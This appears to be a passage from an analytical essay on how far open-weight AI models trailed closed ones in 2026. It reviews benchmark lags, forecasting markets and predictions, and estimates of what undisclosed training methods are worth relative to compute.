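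The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AI timelines (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026). The ninth, in May and June, covered major risks. The highlights in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) include forecasts of losses from cybercrime but not from stolen AI methods. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Delayed releases already distort measured lags, and such restrictions would distort them further.

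A question about the gap would fit best in LEAP's wave on security and geopolitics, which came between the fourth and eighth waves. LEAP may therefore have asked one, even though the highlights of other waves don't include it.

LEAP has also tried a way of scoring forecasts on questions that no event can settle. One question described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match to reality. The organisers could then score forecasts against the panel's choices. A survey could do the same for secrets by asking what share of experts in 2030 will say that OpenAI's undisclosed methods gave it a compute multiplier above 3 in 2026. By then, former employees may have talked and companies may have published old methods, so the experts would know more.

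But such answers are easy to misinterpret. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers to the scenario question as the probabilities of the scenarios, and corrected this after critics objected. Suppose a forecaster thinks a scenario has a 40% chance of happening and that everyone will recognise it if it does. The forecaster's median prediction for the share of the later panel who choose it should then be zero, because probably nobody will. On secrets, even the later panel might be wrong, since companies may never reveal the methods that mattered most.

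## 2026: Predictions of parity and of a widening gap, against the measured lag

By 2026 several organisations were measuring how far open models trailed closed ones, which made it easier to check forecasts that open models would catch up or fall further behind. But the measurements differed. DeepSeek released the open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and by July testers' estimates of its lag behind the frontier ranged from two to eight months.

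The longest estimate of the lag came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, then about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own test results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a similar figure using the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's composite of difficult tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and reports separate results for short tasks and long simulated attacks.

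| Basis for judging V4 Pro | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| CAISI's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

### Public tests and private tests

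CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. From their answers it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day before V4 Pro, got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and chose its tests before seeing the results.

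V4 Pro did well on some of these tests and badly on others.

| Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
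| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI keeps PortBench private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used. V4 Pro's poor results on these two tests suggest that DeepSeek had trained it on public test questions or on very similar problems. But part of the contrast with the public tests arises because every model scored above 90% on the mathematics test, which left little room for a gap. V4 Pro was also far behind on the hacking challenges, even though they came from a public platform.

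A comparison across 17 benchmarks, from about May 2026, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It measured the lag at several score levels on each benchmark, usually 5% apart. The lag was 4–6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the eight private ones.

Part of that difference could come from how people run the tests. To keep private questions away from Chinese developers, testers often use copies of open models hosted by other companies, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The eight-month estimate is therefore a better guide than the two-month one to how V4 Pro would do on unfamiliar problems.

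CAISI (2026) found a shorter lag for the next leading open model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. It judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came from different companies.

### When a model counts as having caught up

Epoch AI's two estimates are shorter than CAISI's, partly because they rely on public tests and partly because of a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or 3.5 months in the detailed calculation. The average covered the scores that both had reached since January 2023. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for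 example, counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of four months, but it had changed how it calculated the lag. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it repeatedly resampled the test results and recalculated all the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

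Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much this rule can affect the measured lag. It scored 151.6, ahead of GPT-5 (150.0) and behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Under the strict rule its lag was at least 153 days, because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. But if the resampling could not separate K2.6 from GPT-5.2 (153.7), the lag might be counted from as late as 5 February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and would then be only 74 days.

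The increase from three months to four is not good evidence that open models were falling behind. The 90% interval around the October estimate ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so four months was well inside it.

Raschka published the measurement closest to the end of the period. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model was released.

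A lag measured at release is therefore shorter than a daily average such as Epoch AI's May estimate. If open developers release a better model every two months, and each one matches a closed model released three months earlier, the lag is three months on each release day and grows to five just before the next. The daily average is then four months, so estimates of three and four months could both describe the same history.

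The lag also varies with the developer's country. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

### Hacking skills

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and gave them five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had few of them, and a model can stall because it lacks one hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

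AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It said its tests probably underestimated open models slightly, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance. It also warned against assuming the lag would keep shrinking, because two closed models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and open models had yet to match them.

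Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, did not do so. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

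Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was strong at building complete working attacks on its own, an ability Mythos Preview had been the first to show five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and had restricted access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, so the finding suited the company's argument. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* supports the finding, reporting that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

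In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That lag is no shorter than the one AISI found for GLM-5.2, so the narrowing AISI saw may already have stopped, although the two organisations used different tests. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Open-weight models can therefore be three or four months behind in general but further behind in particular skills.

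### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these lags run from release dates, so they leave out the time a closed developer has a finished model before releasing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026 (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). Anthropic would then have had the model for 114 days before 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, which they treat as the public version of Mythos.

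Amazon's Ergo shows how much this could lengthen a measured lag. On the Progress Index, Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when Amazon published its weights on 1 December. If Anthropic had a model of that standard in mid-February, the actual lag was 289 days, or more than nine months. The February date is an assumption, but even counting from Mythos Preview's limited release in April would add about two months to the 175 days.

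The published lags understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because those companies delay or withhold some models. Open developers also wait between finishing a model and releasing it, which offsets some of the error. But they probably wait less, since Chinese companies have fewer chips for research and put less effort into safeguards, as a commenter on one of Manifold's markets argued. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the remaining error is.

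### A straight line to 3 December

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the lag of open models behind closed ones on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line of best fit reached zero around 3 December. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, joked about the result, then repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag on those was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

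Both lines used results from the same testing firm. They differ largely because of coding, where open models had gone from about 15 months behind to one or two. On most other measures the lag had grown moderately. If the coding lag fell by 13.5 months and the average over 18 measures did not change, the lag on the other 17 must have grown by an average of about 0.8 months.

An index also combines tests differently from Dborin's second chart. With an index, the scores are averaged first and one lag is measured from the result, whereas the chart showed the average of the lags measured on each test. The two methods can give very different lags, as in this invented example with two tests.

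| | Closed models' gain per month | Open models' lag | Open models' deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 point | 10 months | 10 points |
| Test B | 5 points | 1 month | 5 points |
| Average | 3 points | 5.5 months | 7.5 points |

The lags average 5.5 months. But on an index that averages the two scores, open models are 7.5 points behind a frontier that gains three points a month, a lag of only 2.5 months. The test whose scores rise fastest has the most influence on the index's lag. Coding scores probably rose fastest, in which case the index mostly reflected the area where open models were catching up.

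The starting point also made the line steep. On the Intelligence Index, open models were 9.8 months behind in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. A line from there through V4 Pro's 2.2 months in April 2026 reaches zero in September 2026. A line through GLM-5.2's 3.4 months in June instead reaches zero in late March 2027. Dborin fitted a line to monthly data rather than joining two points, but a forecast that one release can move by half a year deserves little confidence. Any falling straight line also reaches zero eventually, whether or not open models catch up.

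The date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. By Raschka's measure, the lag that day was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, which Raschka chose because Artificial Analysis changes the tests in the Intelligence Index between versions. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin had used, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Dborin had never been very confident in the date, and the post concluded that the choice of measure could produce either parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag.

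Parity would have had a precedent. By Epoch AI's lenient rule, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini in September. But Raschka puts the model 71 days behind at release.

Cloutier and colleagues found another trend that points towards parity. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests, and timed how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They describe the lag as halving with each era, which would make the next lag about 2.4 months.

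That conclusion depends on which closed model marks the start of the era. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is an improvement but not a halving. With only three eras, this one choice determines whether the trend exists. They also don't judge models by test scores alone. Kimi K3 scored above Fable 5 on their combined tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

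### Lambert's bets on a widening gap

Nathan Lambert, who had expected open models to match GPT-4's scores in 2024, predicted in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that closed models' lead would widen. Lambert was surprised that it had not already done so, given how much more computation the closed companies had for training and research. Lambert still expected open developers to continue keeping pace on established tests, since they had enough talent and chips to do so.

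The gap was predicted to widen in abilities that those tests do not measure. Lambert considered closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially for people who bring a new kind of problem every day. Companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on realistic work, and a company whose coding assistant has many users can see which tasks matter and perhaps learn directly from users' reactions. Lambert called this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. A rival could not gain this advantage by reading a paper or stealing a few lines of code, because it would still lack the users.

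Lambert's other main argument was that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising funds, perhaps before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. Lambert did not expect restrictions on distillation to decide the outcome.

The bets have no probabilities and no resolution criteria, so people could disagree about whether they came true. "Clearly draw ahead" could mean a lead in time or in ability. If closed models improve twice as fast while open ones stay three months behind, the difference in scores doubles.

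The evidence so far is mixed. The lag in time has not grown, as Raschka puts Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days behind in November. The gap in points may have widened, since the best open model was nine points behind on the Intelligence Index in mid-2026 and 11 to 12 behind in December, though changes to the index could account for some of that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174, above an earlier trend for reasoning models. In October the leading closed models had been only a little above 166, the score that Gemini 4 Argon shared with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*. Lambert's prediction depends on this kind of faster progress at the frontier, but open developers have had only weeks to respond to it.

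People's votes had already moved in the predicted direction before Lambert wrote. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one on Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. These are percentages of Elo ratings, which are hard to interpret. With d as the difference in rating, the expected share of votes for the stronger model is

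share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d / 400))

The top closed model had 1,503 points, so a 3.3% lead is about 48 points. With that lead, it would win 57% of votes against the open model, compared with about 51% for a 0.5% lead. The gap widened, but users would still have preferred the open model more than 40% of the time.

There is no sign yet of the funding trouble, and both bets are still open. According to CAISI, Z.ai listed its shares in January 2026, and its value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by July. That was about 620 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Such a company can raise money easily while investors stay enthusiastic, but would be vulnerable if they changed their minds. Even if the trouble had started in December, Lambert's delay of three to nine months would put the effect on models between March and September 2027.

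### A market on a one-year lag

A more pessimistic forecast comes from a small Manifold market, *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, which runs until 2030. In about April 2026, its 16 traders put the chance at 75%. The question's premise came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who had apparently written of a one-to-two-year gap in connection with the AI 2027 scenario.

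The word "remain" implies that open models were already a year behind. One commenter objected, citing pairs of models, that the gap had never exceeded eight months since mid-2023. That claim is too strong, since open models were 9.8 months behind on the Intelligence Index in December 2024 and Epoch AI counts 14 months from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2. But the general lags measured in 2026 were all under a year, and the longest was 8–10 months, on private tests.

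Another commenter defended the premise, noting that closed companies use their models internally for months before release. Adding four months of internal use to a lag of 8–10 months gives 12–14 months, which would be enough for Yes. The market is unresolved. It doesn't specify a test or whether unreleased models count, so its creator will have to decide both. The 75% may therefore reflect how traders expected the creator to rule more than their views on open models.

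### First place on a leaderboard

In October 2025, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard in the following year, one of ten predictions listed in Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025). The report later explained that the lab had to take first place on a major ranking of general ability, such as Arena or the Intelligence Index, and that the lead had to survive routine updates. The model did not have to be open, though most of the strongest Chinese models were.

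Kimi K3 came closest in July, when it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the result as a shock to American companies, which had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. But the State of AI Report's criteria exclude narrow results such as a win in one kind of coding. In Arena's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had already replaced as its best model.

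The prediction came due on 8 October, when Benaich published *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). By the report's own criteria, the prediction looks like a miss. State of AI's running totals are consistent with that, having gone from 31 hits among 59 graded predictions to 33 among 69. If the older grades stayed the same, only two of the ten predictions from October 2025 were clear hits. Others on the list, such as AI agents making a real scientific discovery, had a stronger case for being counted among those two.

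FutureSearch (2026), a company that uses AI to research forecasting questions, gave a 13% chance of a harder condition being met in 2027: an open-weight model ranking first on a major general leaderboard for a total of at least 91 days, with a tie counting as half a day. It thought an open model had a 35–45% chance of reaching first place at all, which no open model had done on a broad index. These figures imply that if an open model did reach first place, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of the lead adding up to 91 days.

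FutureSearch expected any open model's time in first place to be short, mainly because the median leader holds the position for only about seven weeks. One open model would have to lead for nearly twice that long, or several would have to reach that total together. Big American companies could also respond quickly with models they had already finished.

Rankings make open models look further behind than they are by other measures. In mid-2026 the highest-ranked clearly open-weight model on Arena, GLM-5.1, was about 27th, but it was only 36 Elo points behind Fable 5. At that gap, voters would have preferred it over Fable 5 about 45% of the time. Because so many models had similar scores, a modest improvement could move an open model most of the way up the table, and a well-timed release could put it first for a few weeks. FutureSearch's question stays open until the end of 2027.

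## What a lag in months says about the value of undisclosed techniques

Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2024 that open models would stay within a few months of closed ones, and was right. They may have thought that the closed companies had no valuable secrets, or that the secrets were valuable but Chinese developers would get round them by training on closed models' outputs. Both views lead to the same forecast, so its success doesn't favour either. The lag also depends on how much computing power each side has, so we have to correct for that before we can learn anything about methods from it.

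One way to do this is to treat the closed developer's lead in effective compute, E, as the product of two advantages:

E = C × S

C is the closed developer's training compute divided by the open developer's. S is the compute multiplier that the closed developer's methods give it over the open developer. If S is below 1, the open developer has the better methods. S also reflects skill and how well each developer uses published methods, so it only roughly measures the value of undisclosed techniques.

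### From 130 days to a multiplier

At the growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from computation times threefold from algorithms). An open model that is t years behind therefore faces a lead of

E = 15^t

R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released it, so E was about 2.6. For C there are rough figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies short of computing power can compete at the frontier. It puts training at about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for o1 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which makes C equal to 10. Then

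S = 2.6 / 10 = 0.26

Taken literally, this estimate means that OpenAI's methods were about a quarter as efficient as DeepSeek's, even though OpenAI had invented the kind of model that DeepSeek was reproducing. A lag of nine months, typical of open models on private tests in 2026, gives an E of about 7.6 and an S of 0.76. With a tenfold gap in computation, the closed developer appears to have better methods only if the lag exceeds ten months.

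These inputs are rough. Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little computation. The threefold rate is no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table shows S for a tenfold gap in computation at several of these rates.

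| Yearly gain in efficiency | S for a 130-day lag | S for a nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 3-fold | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 10-fold | 0.40 | 1.9 |
| 50-fold | 0.71 | 6.3 |

R1's lag implies an S below 1 at every rate. The nine-month lag could mean that the closed developer's methods were half as good as the open developer's or six times better.

The calculation for R1 is also slightly inconsistent. It lets the frontier's computation grow for 130 days, from o1-preview to the full o1, although the two probably shared a base model. Comparing an open model only with the older closed model it matched avoids this. The two models have equal effective compute, so the ratio of their computation, R, shows how much better the open developer's methods were than the closed developer's older ones. If the closed developer's methods have since improved threefold a year,

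S = 3^t / R

Epoch AI has published estimates of training computation for several suitable models. Two of the pairs below had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests.

| Open model | Older closed model at a similar level | Days between | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | 130 | 10 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93 | 8 | 0.16 |
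| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 173 | 11 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 260 | 7 | 0.32 |

S stays below 1 in every row, even if methods improve tenfold a year. R1 is therefore not the only model with a low value, although Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is as speculative as the one for o1.

S depends heavily on which closed model is used for the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost eight times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Closed developers don't all have the same secrets, so an S calculated against OpenAI is weak evidence about xAI or Anthropic.

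### Why the follower appears to have better methods

DeepSeek may have had better methods than OpenAI in some respects. But several other things can push S below 1, even if OpenAI's secrets have value.

One is distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to write about 800,000 training examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models on them. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, scored 94.3% on the MATH test, against 97.3% for R1. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation. These savings look like better methods because people count only the student's computation, not the teacher's. Epoch AI points out that the idea of effective compute partly breaks down here. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reach a level that someone else has already reached, but doesn't let a developer go further with the same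 computation.

A follower also starts later, and can use what the field has learned in the meantime. DeepSeek released V3, the base of R1, more than seven months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) tries to measure this advantage. For several scores on the Intelligence Index, Scher tracked the least computation any model had used to reach each score, and calculated how fast it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. At 20-fold a year, starting seven months later would cut the computation needed by a factor of about six, which is most of the gap between o1 and R1.

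A commenter objected that Scher's method was unreliable because its rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. Later models are also trained more towards benchmarks and often use more computation for each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for developers who are catching up. Scher's rate includes the gains from distillation, so the two explanations overlap.

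Open developers' apparent efficiency depends partly on which tests are used. With the typical lags from *How far behind are open models?*, E is about 3 on public tests and 7.6 on private ones. Training towards public tests can therefore make an open developer's methods look two or three times better than they are, although faulty test setups may explain some of the difference.

Closed developers also delay releasing models. If OpenAI had a model four months ahead of the best one it was selling in January 2025, R1's true lag was about 250 days, which raises S from 0.26 to 0.64.

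Finally, C and S are not really separate, because developers use a lot of computation to find out which methods work. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research computation at all three companies it compared, including MiniMax and Z.ai. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more secrets, but in a comparison of final training runs, those discoveries count entirely toward S.

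Some methods also gain value with scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If a company had kept such a design secret, its S would have depended on its C.

### A statistical check

Mertens and colleagues estimate S without relying on lags, using a regression on 809 models. Overall, they attribute 14–18% of the differences in performance to the developer, and 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation. The 14–18% figure comes from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

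The percentages seem to show that secrets hardly matter at the frontier, but they depend on how much computation varied. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, it grew about 5,000-fold. That added 2.9 to the log-odds of the score. Progress shared by the whole field added 0.7, and the change of developer from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. (GPT-4.5 was also inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which took away 1.3.)

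Almost any secret would have a small effect compared with a factor of 5,000. But OpenAI and DeepSeek differed in computation by a factor of only about ten, so a secret with a multiplier of ten would have as much effect as that whole difference. According to the regression, it would raise a score from 73% to 86%. Computation can therefore explain nearly all the progress at the frontier over two years while secrets still determine which of two rivals is ahead.

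The same regression gives a value for S, from its estimates for OpenAI (0.81), DeepSeek (0.28) and a tenfold increase in computation (0.79):

S = 10^((0.81 − 0.28) / 0.79) ≈ 4.6

This estimate implies that OpenAI has much better methods, which is the opposite of what the lags imply. But OpenAI's effect is very uncertain. One standard error either way gives a range for S of about 0.6 to 35, and two would include the 0.26 from R1's lag. When Mertens and colleagues restrict the sample to major developers, their figures imply an S of only 1.9.

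The estimate also depends on how one counts computation. Mertens and colleagues multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. They put DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8 operations, whereas Epoch AI puts it at 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 19 times less. The formula gives the larger figure if all 671 billion of V3's parameters are counted, but V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token. If every DeepSeek model in the sample were overcounted by the same factor, correcting the error would cut S from 4.6 to about 0.25, reversing which company seems to have the better methods. The right correction is probably smaller, because OpenAI's models may have a similar design and the errors would then partly cancel.

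Company-specific techniques play a larger role in small, efficient models. To measure this, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 10^23.1 operations to train, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B took about a fiftieth of that. Shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed roughly equally to the reduction.

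However, company-specific techniques are not necessarily secret, and the category includes the use of teacher models. Microsoft has one of the highest multipliers in the study, about 60, and makes the Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a good example of what training on text written by other models can achieve. So some of the "secret sauce" in small models is distillation, which anyone with access to a good teacher model can try.

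The study also shows that a single company's models can differ widely in how efficiently they use computation. After accounting for computation, developer and date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a mathematics test the factor was 186. With that much variation, a lag between two models may reflect a lucky or unlucky training run as much as their developers' usual methods.

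The study's data end in March 2025 and its main analysis leaves out reasoning models, so it provides almost no evidence about the methods behind the lags of 2025 and 2026. Its results do make it hard to argue that undisclosed techniques alone advanced the frontier, because computation could not have predicted scores so well if they had.

### Can a follower make up for a tenfold gap?

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI examines whether companies can make up for having less computation by using it better. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers whether companies like MiniMax and Z.ai could keep up by inventing better methods, reproducing the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models. Each approach would help only if it benefited the poorer company more than the richer one.

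Epoch AI expects richer companies to invent faster than small developers, although scarcity might make the small ones more inventive. Richer companies can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

Reproducing a method can be quick once people know it works. Academics with little information came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish. Even a follower that learned every secret on release day might need three months to train its own model, while the leader kept improving.

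Epoch AI found distillation the most convincing of the three, because it clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch estimated, with little confidence, that distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities by several-fold, but less than tenfold. It concluded that followers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might change that.

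The best reply is that open models have kept up much better than this reasoning suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, wrote in February that many other experts shared his surprise at how well they had kept up. He put the gap at about six months and saw no sign of it growing. As an explanation, he suggested that performance may rise with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount and even a very large advantage in computation gives only a modest lead.

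The two positions are closer than they look. If both sides had equally good methods, a tenfold gap in computation would produce a lag of about ten months, given 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. The lag would stay constant as long as the gap did, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap has not changed much. The lag measured on private tests, 8–10 months, is almost what computation alone predicts. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the average lag of four months in early 2026 implies that followers had made up a factor of about four. Epoch AI expected them to recover "several times", so the evidence fits its judgment and also supports Lambert's observation that a tenth of the computation is enough to stay within a year of the frontier.

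They disagree more about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, examines these numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
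| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had together obtained 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models' post-training meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's share to make a negligible difference to its next model. He also argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning matters more, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. Epoch AI accepts this limit but still considers distillation the most important way for followers to narrow the gap. Anthropic goes further and says Chinese companies have stayed close because of distillation and loopholes in export controls, though it would benefit from tighter rules on both.

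A short lag is consistent with both sides of this disagreement. If followers rely heavily on distillation, the closed companies' methods could be worth much more than the lag suggests, and the lag would grow if those companies stopped selling access to their best models. If Lambert is right, followers stay close mainly because their own methods are about as good, and stealing the leaders' secrets would gain them little.

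### Questions that would isolate the secrets

Forecasting platforms could learn more from questions about when open models will catch up if they also asked how much computation the open model will use. Scher made a prediction of this kind using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released in September 2025, was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. He predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as many. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted 3 × 10²³, about a thirteenth. Scoring these predictions properly requires the version of the index from that time. Such forecasts separate computation from efficiency, but they don't separate the effect of secret methods from the effects of published methods and distillation.

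A survey could go further by holding everything except the secrets constant:

> A developer has the same raw data as the maker of [closed model], equally skilled staff, and as much computing power for both experiments and the final training run. It may use any method that was public on the day the model came out, but may not train on the outputs of any closed model. By what factor would it have to increase the computation of its final training run to match the model on a private test?

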